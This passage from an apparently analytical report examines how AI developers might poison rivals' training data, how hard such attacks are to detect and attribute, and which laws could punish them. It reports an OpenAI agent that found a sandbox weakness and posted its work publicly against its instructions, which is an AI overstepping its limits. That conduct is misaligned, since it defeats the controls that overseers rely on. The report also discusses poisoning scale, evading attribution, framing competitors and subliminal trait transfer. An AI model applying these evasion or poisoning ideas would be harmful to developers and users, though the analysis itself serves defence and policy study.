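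A polluter can post text on somebody else's site and wait for a rival's crawler to collect it, so it never has to contact the rival. The rival's records will then show a web address and a date, but no customer, payment or log-in.

Larger campaigns are harder to hide. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor would fit on one cheap website, but shifting a model's preferences may take far more. The smallest share of planted text that Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001% of training tokens. In a dataset the size of DCLM-Baseline, that would be 38 million tokens, or about 38,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. The polluter would have to publish even more, because filters would discard some. With each extra site or account, the polluter is more likely to make a traceable mistake, such as reusing a payment card or logging in from the office.

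Account records may lead only to a middleman. Uren describes a grey market that sells access to American models in China, with fake identity documents, foreign phone numbers and proxy services that hide where requests come from. When fake documents fail, agents recruit real people in low-income countries to complete the identity checks. In an investigation of biological research, Anthropic found that one suspicious account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

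Developers can also buy logs of other people's conversations with a model, as Tom's Hardware points out. The buyer then needs no account with the model's provider. A polluter could similarly work through intermediaries, such as by paying a marketing agency to publish articles. The agency's invoices might identify the client, but its staff might believe that the articles were advertising.

### Evidence from a polluter's own defences

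A polluter that trains on the same public data has to deal with its own pollution, so the measures it takes to protect its own models may also provide evidence. This is an inference, and no investigator appears to have used it publicly.

To avoid training on its own pages, the polluter has to recognise them or use only copies of the web made before the campaign. It could recognise them by keeping a list of their addresses or hashes, or by putting a private watermark in the text. An investigator with access to the company's systems might find the list, the watermark key or an unusual gap in the data.

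If the polluted pages make specific false claims, an outside investigator could ask every large developer's newest model about them. If one developer's model never repeats the claims, its rivals' models often do, and nothing else explains the difference, that developer might have known which pages to avoid.

Immunity has many innocent explanations. The developer might have a better spam filter, older data or a licence for more reliable sources. Its fine-tuning might have removed the false beliefs, as it largely did in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested. It might also have been lucky. Suppose five uninvolved developers each have an independent 30% chance of escaping the damage for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Accusing whichever developer escaped would therefore be a serious mistake.

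A polluter could even frame a competitor. Many websites publicly state which companies' crawlers they want to keep out. If the polluter posts on sites that block a particular competitor, that competitor's model may be the only one to escape the pollution, and suspicion will fall on the wrong company.

A filter list would be much better evidence than immunity, though investigators would still have to rule out ordinary filtering. A filter that kept a random 1% of pages, about the share DCLM-Baseline kept, would drop all 250 pages of a small campaign about 8% of the time. A real filter would drop them all more often if they looked like spam. Investigators should therefore compare the polluted pages with similar harmless ones, preferably from the same sites. An ordinary filter should treat both groups alike, so a list that removed the polluted pages but kept the harmless ones would need an explanation.

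The developer might explain that it blocked the pollution after discovering it, as any victim would want to. Comparing the date a page was added to the blocklist with the date it was published could test this explanation. If the list contained the page's exact address before anyone had published the page, the company must have known about it in advance. An earlier block on the whole website would be much weaker evidence, because developers block entire sites for many reasons.

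Some kinds of pollution don't require such precautions. A backdoor need not affect ordinary performance, so a polluter might leave the same one in its own model and make sure that its users never enter the trigger, although outsiders who learned the trigger could then use it. A company with no filter list could therefore still be responsible.

### Leaks, whistleblowers and court orders

Outsiders can rarely see a company's filter lists or internal messages without a leak, an insider or a court order. Even a leak may not show what the company did. The leaked Claude Code files revealed the setting for decoy tools but not whether Anthropic had ever used it. Similarly, a leaked filter list would not show whether the company had used it unless it came with records of the relevant training runs.

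An insider could provide information that a leaked program lacks, such as the reason for a decision. A large campaign would probably involve several people, because somebody has to write the text, pay for the websites and change the training filters. Any of them might have messages that show what the company intended. Investigators would still need to check an insider's account against dated records, since a former employee might have a grudge or now work for a competitor.

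Whistleblowers have patchy legal protection. US trade-secret law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but making a rival's programming assistant worse would probably not count as one. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but an employee might struggle to say which part of the Act a polluter had broken.

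A lawsuit can force a company to open its records. In *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched OpenAI's training data on secured computers. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A victim of pollution would want to search a suspect's data similarly, but with enough identifying detail to tell staff from customers.

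The victim would need some evidence before a court allowed such a search. It could start by searching Common Crawl, which needs no one's permission, to find when the polluted pages appeared and which sites changed together. Those findings might justify subpoenas to the sites' hosts for payment and log-in records. If those records led to a developer or its contractor, the victim could then ask for the developer's filter lists and internal messages. If the hosts had already deleted their logs, the victim might have no grounds for that request.

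## Where does detection break down?

Detection can fail at any of three steps, and better tools for one do not improve the others. A developer may not notice a small loss of quality, may not find the text that caused it, or may be unable to show that another company intended the harm.

### Noticing the damage

Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 questions each, and both have a true accuracy of 80%. Their scores will still differ a little, because a different 1,000 questions would have given slightly different results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error, or typical size of this chance variation, is

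SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The gap between two independently tested models has a standard error of √(1.26² + 1.26²), or about 1.79 points. It must reach 1.96 times that, about 3.5 points, before the developer can distinguish it from chance at the 95% level.

A true loss of exactly 3.5 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. A loss would have to be about 5 points for the test to catch it four times out of five. The developer would need about 25,000 questions to catch a one-point loss equally often.

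Giving both models the same questions lowers the detection threshold, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. If their results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.5 points to about 2.5.

Larger tests also help, but less than one might hope. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not statistically significant after correcting for the 36 possible comparisons. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so a question-by-question comparison might have confirmed more of the gaps. A developer that runs many tests needs a similar correction. With 20 independent tests at the 95% level, an undamaged model has a 64% chance of seeming to differ on at least one.

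These figures ignore variation in training itself. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, changed only the random seed, which determines the order of the data and some of the starting values. It reports that results on a 1,000-item test varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 points. Pretraining may vary less or more. *Signal and Noise* (2025) explains that measuring this variation in large models is too expensive because it requires training the same model several times.

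A developer usually has one finished model and no otherwise identical model trained without the polluted data to compare it with. It can compare the new model with its predecessor, but the two will differ in data, size and training methods. If the developer expected a gain of six points and pollution reduced that by two, it would see a gain of four, which looks like a slightly disappointing success rather than an attack.

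Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, argues that attacks meant to make a model less capable are relatively easy to detect with benchmarks and performance monitoring. That is probably right for a large drop, but it is less convincing for a drop of two points on a benchmark or a loss in a subject that none of the developer's tests cover. A small loss could still matter commercially when the leading models are only a point apart.

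### Delay and discarded evidence

Even a developer that notices the damage will notice it late, because months can pass between the crawl and the finished model. By then the hosts' log-in records may be gone, and other sites may have copied or reworded the pages, which makes the original source harder to find. The developer may also have started training its next model on the same crawl.

Filters destroy a different kind of evidence, the polluted documents they discard. Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone who pollutes public data cannot control whether the text survives filtering, so they have to post a lot of it. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of the pages that reached the filters passed them. At that rate, a polluter who wanted 250 documents in the training set would need about 4,500 to reach the filters, which would discard about 4,300 of them.

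If quality filters discard most of a pollution campaign's pages, most of the evidence would be in those discarded pages. They might share a host, a publication date or an odd turn of phrase that 250 scattered pages left in the dataset would not reveal. But filters only decide whether to keep a page, and developers don't normally check where the rejected ones came from. If the filters stop the whole campaign, nobody sees a damaged model and investigates, so the known cases would understate the number of attempts. Developers could catch more attempts fairly cheaply by keeping a sample of rejected pages and checking it for sudden clusters of similar text.

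### Harm that nobody can see in the text

Once a developer has some suspicious text, the obvious next step is to read it. Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up its teacher's trait from unrelated data, shows that this can fail. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

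1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat" far more often than it did before. A person checking the training data would have seen only numbers.

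The usual explanation depends on the two models having the same origin. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it geometrically. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from. Giving the teacher its trait moves it a distance ε in some direction d, to θ₀ + εd. Training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student by a small step s. The squared distance between student and teacher changes by

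|s|² − 2ε(s · d)

where d has length 1. If the step points even slightly in the teacher's direction, s · d is positive, and a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. For example, with ε = 1, a step of length 0.1 and s · d = 0.02, the squared distance changes by 0.01 − 0.04, or −0.03. The student moves towards everything that distinguishes the teacher from the original model, including its fondness for cats.

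This argument doesn't apply to models that start from different parameters, and early experiments found no transfer between them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since found some transfer between unrelated models, though usually much less. The paper compared students fine-tuned on a teacher's number lists with control students fine-tuned on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control did, and the median rise in that preference among those students.

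| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
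| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of these models were small (160 million parameters for Pythia and a billion for OLMo), and the traits were harmless preferences. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to need long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched how often the biased teacher used each number but were otherwise random. These lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. An examiner who compared number frequencies across thousands of documents might therefore find evidence that no reader could. But the examiner would need similar text from an unbiased version of the teacher for comparison, and a suspected polluter is unlikely to provide it.

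Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. In one of their experiments, about 50% of a student model's answers named wolves when its system prompt matched the one used in training, but only 13% did when there was no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. They also found that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect while updating all the parameters of a small Pythia model. Whether the effect survives full updates matters for pollution because pretraining updates every parameter.

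None of these experiments scattered the teacher's text through a web-sized dataset, so subliminal learning is not yet a realistic way to harm a rival. But it does give reason to doubt that reading a dataset can prove it harmless. More generally, Banerjee and Aarne report that filters that inspect training data have proved insufficient against some forms of deliberate poisoning.

An accuser might have no false sentence to show a judge. The only direct evidence would come from retraining a model without the suspicious text. At full scale, retraining would involve the same cost and random variation that made the damage hard to notice.

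### Neglect or design

Even if investigators find false statements in programming tutorials that a rival's subsidiary published, the rival could answer that it only wanted cheap web traffic and didn't check the tutorials. That explanation is plausible even when it is untrue.

One way to help distinguish carelessness from intent is to check whether carelessness alone could explain the number of errors. If investigators know which model wrote a set of faulty tutorials, they can have it generate similar ones and count the mistakes. Suppose 4% contain a serious mistake. A careless publisher of 200 tutorials would then put out about eight bad ones. If 60 are bad, somebody probably asked for mistakes or selected for them, though the publisher might instead have used an older model or poor instructions.

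Another clue is whether the pages make commercial sense. A publisher who wants visitors runs advertising and tries to rank well in search engines. If the pages have no advertising, no links from the site's own menus and a setting that blocks search engines, it is hard to see what they were for, unless they were meant for crawlers that collect training data.

The company's response to a complaint is also informative. A careless publisher has little reason to keep its tutorials online once it learns they are wrong. If the company leaves them up and orders more like them, it at least knows about the harm. It still may not intend that harm, so the best evidence of intent would be an internal message that gives the company's reason, or a record showing that it had correct versions and published the wrong ones.

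Investigators would probably need several suspicious features to identify a polluter, because careless publishers vastly outnumber polluters. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 careless publishers for every polluter, and that a feature appears on 90% of polluters' sites but only 1% of careless publishers' sites. Finding that feature raises the chance that a site belongs to a polluter from 0.1% to about 8%. Finding a second, independent feature that is equally telling raises it to about 89%.

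A clever polluter would choose a method with an innocent explanation. It could run a real content business with real advertising and correct every error that anyone reports. The company would look conscientious, but the unreported errors would still reach crawlers.

### When nobody at the company gave the order

Evidence that seems to implicate a company may implicate only somebody who worked for it. If a contractor wrote the harmful pages, the company's responsibility depends mainly on what it asked for, who approved the work and whether anyone checked it. A company that ordered deliberate errors is as responsible as if its own staff had written them. If it ordered ordinary articles and the contractor cut corners, it is responsible for poor supervision but not for pollution.

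Contractors can also work for the victim. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. A developer that finds harmful text in that data should investigate its own suppliers before accusing anyone of polluting the web.

An employee might also act alone, out of a grudge or to impress a manager. Tracing accounts to individual researchers, as Anthropic says it did with DeepSeek, would identify the people involved but not show whether their employer had approved. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. A company would struggle more to disown its chief executive's actions than a junior employee's, but anyone inside the company may also find them harder to discover.

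AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, may also publish material without any person deciding to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from a test of an internal model. The model was working on a task from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the public internet, and then posted its work.

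OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from a competitor's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest.

The contribution was useful and nobody meant any harm, so this was not pollution. But an agent could publish flawed code or false results in the same way, and other people and models could reuse them before anyone withdrew them. The company that ran the agent would then be responsible for the publication, since it chose the task, gave the model its tools and built the barrier that failed, while the contest's organisers only wrote instructions for ordinary participants. An accusation of deliberate pollution would still fail unless somebody at the company had wanted the harmful text published.

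That would change if the company knew its agents did this and let them continue. OpenAI says it paused internal access to the model over this and similar incidents, then added monitoring that can stop a session. A company that did nothing after the first incident would have a much weaker excuse if it happened again.

A developer that deliberately polluted training data could also blame its agent. Anyone with access to the company's logs could check that claim, because the logs should contain the agent's instructions, its actions and any warnings that staff ignored. Outsiders would see only a GitHub account and some code. In the speedrun case, they know the instructions because OpenAI chose to publish them.

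### Multiplying the links

A real campaign ends in a proven case only if every step succeeds. The probabilities below are assumptions, because there are no past cases from which to estimate them. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have.

| Step | Assumed chance | Overall chance if this step improves by 0.1 | Overall chance if this step always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
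| The victim notices the damage | 0.5 | 3.6% | 6% |
| Investigators trace the text to a model | 0.4 | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| They tie the text to a company | 0.3 | 4% | 10% |
| They prove that the company meant harm | 0.5 | 3.6% | 6% |

With the assumed values, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%. The second value is only 0.4 because watermarks may be missing or forged, and classifiers may do badly on edited text.

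Improving the weakest step by a fixed amount always raises the product of all the steps most. The weakest step here is tying the text to a company, which suggests that longer-lasting hosting and payment records would help more than a better test of which model wrote a page. The ranking would change if another step were weaker or much easier to improve. A developer could also notice more damage by investigating every gap significant at the 90% level. This would lower its threshold on the 1,000-question test from 3.5 points to 2.9, but double its rate of false alarms from 5% to 10%.

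Skipping a step can help more than improving one. If payment records identify the company, investigators may not need to know which model wrote the text, or whether a model wrote it at all. Removing that step raises the overall chance from 3% to 7.5% (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5). An insider could bypass all four steps. If there were an independent 5% chance that an employee came forward with conclusive records, the overall chance would rise from 3% to nearly 8%.

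The 3% is very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering each by 0.2 gives about 0.2%, and raising each by 0.2 gives about 15%.

These two results can also represent two kinds of polluter. Suppose half of all polluters are careful and have the lower chances at every step, while the other half are careless and have the higher ones. The average chances at each step are still 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives 3%, but the average chance of a proven case is about 7.4%, because a polluter that makes mistakes at one step tends to make them at the others. About 99% of the proven cases would involve the careless half, so even a steady run of convictions would provide very little information about careful polluters.

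## Which laws could make a polluter pay?

A polluter could face claims under several general laws, but no law in the United States, the European Union or China specifically covers spoiling a rival's training data, and no court is known to have ruled against an AI developer for doing it. The claims that fit best would usually cost the polluter too little to deter it, and the largest penalties apply mainly to companies that dominate their market.

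Two invented cases show how the laws would work. In the dataset case, a developer uses a false name to upload programming exercises with planted errors to a public data-sharing site. It describes the exercises as tested, and several rivals train on them. In the copier case, a developer sends wrong answers only to accounts it believes are copying its model. Both cases assume that the victim can prove who did it.

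### Damage to a computer

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its most relevant provision, as published on govinfo, covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. The Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A company can usually sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

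In the dataset case, the exercises are information, and the polluter wanted its rivals to receive them. A model that writes faulty code because of them has arguably lost some of its integrity. But the victim's own crawler fetched the files, and its engineers trained the model on them. The polluter would argue that the victim authorised everything that happened on its computers, and that no file has changed since the victim downloaded it.

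The victim could reply that people who download a file with a hidden virus also asked for the file but did not agree to the virus. That reply is reasonable on authorisation but weaker on damage, because a virus runs by itself, while a text does nothing until someone trains on it. The case law is mixed. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted that a flood of ordinary calls and emails could damage a company's systems by making them harder to use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), however, the Supreme Court described the Act as concerned with technological harms, such as corrupted files. A court that followed *Van Buren* closely would probably reject the claim.

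The copier case is weaker still. The developer itself sends the wrong answer, which is clearly a transmission, but the copier asked for a reply and had usually accepted terms warning that answers may be wrong.

Even a victim who wins a lawsuit would normally recover only economic losses. Prosecutors can seek up to ten years in prison for an individual who intentionally causes damage, but they would have to prove the same doubtful elements beyond reasonable doubt.

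### Fraud, interference and false advertising

Fraud may be the best claim in the dataset case because the polluter described the exercises as tested. The victim would have to prove that this description was false, that the polluter knew it was false and wanted others to rely on it, and that the victim reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Reasonable reliance is the weak point, because a court may doubt that a large developer should trust an anonymous upload without checking a sample. A polluter could also avoid most of the risk by making no claims about the data.

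Interference with business relationships covers deliberate attempts to take away someone's customers by wrongful means. In California, the victim must show that it had a relationship with a customer that would probably have earned it money, that the polluter knew of the relationship and set out to disrupt it, and that this caused a loss. The conduct must also be wrongful for some other reason, such as fraud, so the claim may fail if the fraud claim does. The loss is also difficult to prove, because customers switch models for many reasons and few will say that they left over errors from one dataset.

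Trade libel requires that someone made a false statement about the victim's product to other people, knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding the truth, and that the statement caused a specific financial loss. The claim fails in the dataset case because a faulty sorting algorithm contains no statement about anyone's product. Trade libel would fit much better if the planted text were a false claim that a rival's assistant leaks passwords.

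The federal false-advertising law, the Lanham Act, has a similar gap. It covers false or misleading statements about goods or services in commercial advertising that are likely to influence buyers and that harm the plaintiff's sales or reputation. An anonymous dataset that promotes no product is hardly advertising. In the copier case, a developer that advertises its model as accurate while secretly spoiling some answers is more exposed to a claim, but the copier would have to show that the advertising itself harmed its sales or reputation.

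The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more freedom because it does not have to fit the conduct into an older category such as libel. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. Uploading data under a false name to weaken competitors looks like a plausible violation. Secretly selling a worse service to some customers might also count as deceptive. But only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and a first case normally ends with an order to stop. If the company then breaks the order, the FTC can seek fines of a little over $50,000 per violation, but the victim would probably still receive nothing.

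### Sabotage by a monopolist

The best American precedent for punishing sabotage of a rival is *Conwood Company, L.P. v. United States Tobacco Company* (2002), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a $1.05 billion award against United States Tobacco. The company had about 77% of the American market for moist snuff, a type of smokeless tobacco, and Conwood had about 13.5%.

Shops sold snuff from racks that also carried much of its advertising, because the law restricted tobacco advertising elsewhere. United States Tobacco's sales staff removed Conwood's racks without the shops' permission and threw them away. Conwood had to replace as many as 20,000 racks in some months, at a cost of up to $100,000 a month. United States Tobacco also advised shops on which brands to stock, and Conwood presented evidence that its rival had used this role to give the shops misleading sales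 figures.

Conwood sued under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant has monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competition, and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals instead of offering something better. The jury awarded $350 million, which the trial court tripled, as antitrust law requires. *United States Tobacco Co. v. Conwood* (2002), by WLF, a legal foundation that opposed the award, calls the award the largest in the history of antitrust enforcement. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in January 2003.

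Two parts of the judgment would help a victim of pollution. United States Tobacco argued that Conwood's sales and profits had grown during the campaign, but the judges accepted that they could have grown much more without it. A developer whose new model improved less than expected could likewise argue that it would have improved more without the pollution. The court also did not require Conwood to prove what happened in each of 300,000 shops, so by analogy a developer might not have to prove the effect of each polluted document.

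A developer's loss would be harder to estimate than Conwood's. Conwood's expert compared states where the company already had a strong position in 1990 with states where it did not. He attributed the difference in growth to the sabotage and estimated damages of $313 million to $488 million. WLF called this method "junk science". A developer has only one finished model instead of dozens of state markets to compare, although it could compare the model's progress in polluted and unpolluted subjects.

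Proving monopoly power is probably the biggest obstacle to a Section 2 claim. United States Tobacco did not dispute that it had monopoly power, but several developers now sell leading AI models, and a company with close competitors would struggle to control prices or exclude rivals. A claim of attempted monopolisation requires a dangerous probability of success and a specific intent to destroy competition or build a monopoly. The Sixth Circuit also said that ordinary business wrongs violate Section 2 only in "rare gross cases", where they have a significant and lasting effect on competition. A campaign that made one rival's programming assistant slightly worse until its next release would not qualify.

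Conwood also had little trouble with attribution. Shop managers and Conwood's own staff had seen United States Tobacco's employees remove racks. One Conwood salesman testified that his counterpart at United States Tobacco said his bonus depended on how many racks he removed.

### What European law covers

The EU's closest equivalent to Section 2 is Article 102 of its founding treaty, which prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. A company can be dominant without being a monopoly, but dominance is uncommon below a market share of 40%. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under EU rules, victims can sue for their actual losses but not for triple damages.

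The Commission has already treated spreading misleading information as an abuse of dominance. In 2024 it fined the drug company Teva €462.6 million for misusing patents and spreading misleading claims about a competing medicine. Polluted training data would corrupt a competitor's model rather than mislead doctors, but the purpose would be similar. National laws may also help where no company is dominant. Germany's unfair-competition law, for example, prohibits deliberately obstructing a competitor, regardless of market share. This ban fits the dataset case unusually well, though the victim would recover only its own loss.

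The AI Act, in contrast, puts the security duties on the developer whose data is poisoned. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or medical use, to take measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of their training data. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks. Neither article prohibits poisoning another developer's data. The Act's list of banned practices, which covers manipulating people in certain harmful ways, does not cover manipulating another company's model.

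A developer whose training data was poisoned may have to pay its own users. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI-generated summaries, which the court distinguished from ordinary search results. That case did not involve poisoning, but if someone plants false statements, the developer could face claims from the people harmed while it is still trying to identify the culprit.

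### Chinese cases on planted content

Chinese courts have come closer to the problem in cases about AI-written marketing. *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权* (马, 2026) describes a dispute between two sellers of stock-management software in Wuxi. One used AI to write tens of thousands of articles presented as reviews of products in the field, including its competitor's. People who searched for the competitor found these articles, which linked to the publisher's own software.

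The court found unfair competition, noted that the articles had caused "data pollution", and awarded the competitor 3,000 yuan, or about $440. The seller was seeking search traffic, not trying to affect a model's training, so this was not pollution in the sense used here. But the case shows that a Chinese court can treat mass-produced text as a wrong against a competitor. According to Mondaq's *AI를 이용한 타인 제품 허위 평가 기사 날조•편승 트래픽 유도 행위의 부정경쟁*, a Korean translation of the official summary, the court relied on the general clause of the unfair-competition law, which requires good faith and commercial ethics. A polluter would have trouble avoiding such a broad rule.

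China's Supreme People's Court included the Wuxi case among nine model cases in September 2026. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Anti-Unfair Competition* (2026) explains that these cases guide lower courts but do not bind them.

A court in Hangzhou ordered two companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan ($14,723) over a tool that generated fake product recommendations in the platform's style. The court decided that the platform's collection of authentic posts was a competitive interest the law could protect, according to People's Daily Online's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*. The site that hosts the corrupted exercises in the dataset case could make a similar argument. A developer that only crawls the public web would find that argument harder to make, because it neither built nor maintains the collection.

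Chinese companies also plant text for AI systems to find. *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞* (陈, 2026) describes a television test of a paid service that does this. An industry insider made up a smart bracelet and used the service to publish articles about it. Within two hours, a chatbot was repeating the made-up features. After 11 articles over three days, two chatbots recommended the bracelet. The speed suggests that the chatbots looked up the articles online rather than training on them. A lawyer quoted in the report thinks feeding a model large amounts of false content could count as unfair competition against its developer.

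Competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) point out in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that a seller who invents rankings can be liable for false marketing even if no AI system ever repeats them. A claim that the seller obstructed the AI service requires proof of technical interference and its effects, and one false answer is not enough. They suggest testing the service repeatedly over time and comparing the results with records of when the content went online. 葛 (2026), in *论生成式引擎优化的经济法规制*, also favours applying existing law, including the general clause, to content written to influence AI answers.

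China's Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Legal 500's *News & Cases From China* (2026) lists false advertising, fabricated traffic figures and fake reviews among the practices that courts should treat as unfair competition. Corrupting a rival's training data is not on that list. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) explains that the guidance protects datasets through copyright, trade-secret and unfair-competition law. These protections mainly help owners whose data someone has taken or misused, whereas a polluter corrupts data without taking it.

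An evidence rule in the guidance may matter more. A court may decide disputed facts against a party that controls electronic records and refuses without good reason to produce them, according to Legal 500's *最高法《AI纠纷意见》出炉，企业该注意哪些知识产权问题？* (2026). A suspected polluter could then lose by withholding its filter lists, although the victim would still need enough evidence to bring the case.

A Shanghai case shows why courts should be careful with evidence from AI systems. Mondaq's *全国初、AIの「幻覚」を悪用した商標権侵害訴訟に10万元の司法制裁* reports that a company repeatedly searched for its trademark and another firm's name until Baidu's AI system associated the two. The company then sued for trademark infringement. The court dismissed the claim and fined the company 100,000 yuan for fabricating evidence, not for harming Baidu. A developer could make its own model give a false answer and accuse a rival of causing it.

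### Spoiling a copier's data as self-help

A developer in the copier case would probably argue that it was protecting itself against a company that had broken its terms of use. Suing a company in another country might take years and recover nothing. The US agencies' advice to alter answers subtly when a developer suspects distillation would also help the developer, although it cannot change the law or bind a court.

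The law allows some self-help, but the response must be proportionate. In the classic American case, *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a couple rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who entered a bedroom in their empty farmhouse. It badly injured a man who had broken in to steal old bottles, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of damages to him. Wrong answers are far less serious than a gunshot, but the case shows that a wrongdoer keeps some legal protection and that the law limits the traps an owner can set.

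The developer's legal options depend on what the copier did wrong. Using stolen payment details is a crime, but training on a model's answers from an account opened honestly may be only a breach of contract. US copyright law requires a human author, so it probably does not protect the answers. For a breach of contract, the developer can close the account and sue, but it does not gain a general right to damage the copier's product.

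The developer would also have to explain why it used deception instead of refusing to answer. Anthropic's visible fallback to a weaker model protects Claude Fable 5 without giving anyone false information. A measure is also hard to defend as necessary if it hurts customers more than copiers, as wrong answers did in Jiang's experiment.

A company that paid for normal answers but received spoiled ones because its requests looked suspicious could sue the developer for breach of contract. The developer's honest but mistaken belief that the company was a copier would not normally be a defence. Terms that disclaim accuracy or limit liability might be, but they would help less if the developer had knowingly sent wrong answers.

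Under EU competition law since *United Brands* (1978), a dominant company may take reasonable and proportionate steps to protect its commercial interests when a competitor attacks them, but not if its real purpose is to strengthen its dominance and abuse it. Polluting the data sent to one account after clear evidence of copying might pass this test, but secretly doing this to every account that belongs to a competitor would probably fail.

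None of this helps the polluter in the dataset case, who invited strangers to download the files. A website owner has a better argument if they tell crawlers to stay away and serve corrupted text to those that ignore the notice. But a crawler may pass that text on to a public archive, and developers who use the archive may never see the notice.

### How large the penalty would have to be

Proving a violation is not enough to deter one. The economist Gary Becker set out the usual condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about its average profit will be deterred if

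p × S > G

where p is the probability of a sanction, S is its size and G is the gain from the offence. Suppose pollution would earn a developer $30 million, and the chance of a proven case is 0.03, the illustrative estimate from the previous section. The sanction must then exceed $30 million / 0.03, or $1 billion.

The table applies the condition to a polluter that has annual revenue of $20 billion and caused its victim to lose $100 million. The last column shows how likely a sanction would have to be for the polluter to break even.

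| Legal route | Sanction in the example | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| US computer-damage lawsuit | $100 million | 30% |
| US interference lawsuit, with punitive damages equal to the loss | $200 million | 15% |
| Sherman Act lawsuit, with triple damages | $300 million | 10% |
| EU abuse of dominance, maximum fine | $2 billion | 1.5% |
| First FTC order | No fine | None |
| Award as large as in the Hangzhou case | $14,723 | None |

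With a 3% chance of a sanction, only the maximum EU fine would deter this polluter, and the Commission could impose it only on a dominant company. If a quarter of proven polluters were dominant, the chance would fall from 3% to 0.75% for a company unsure whether it was dominant, and the sanction would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it.

Delay weakens the threat further. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine it pays in five years costs it about 62% as much as one it pays today. The fine needed to deter it therefore rises from $1 billion to about $1.6 billion.

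However, polluting a public source can harm many developers. Five developers that each lost $100 million could together win $1.5 billion in triple damages under the Sherman Act. Each would have to prove its own loss, and the polluter would have to be a monopolist or close to becoming one.

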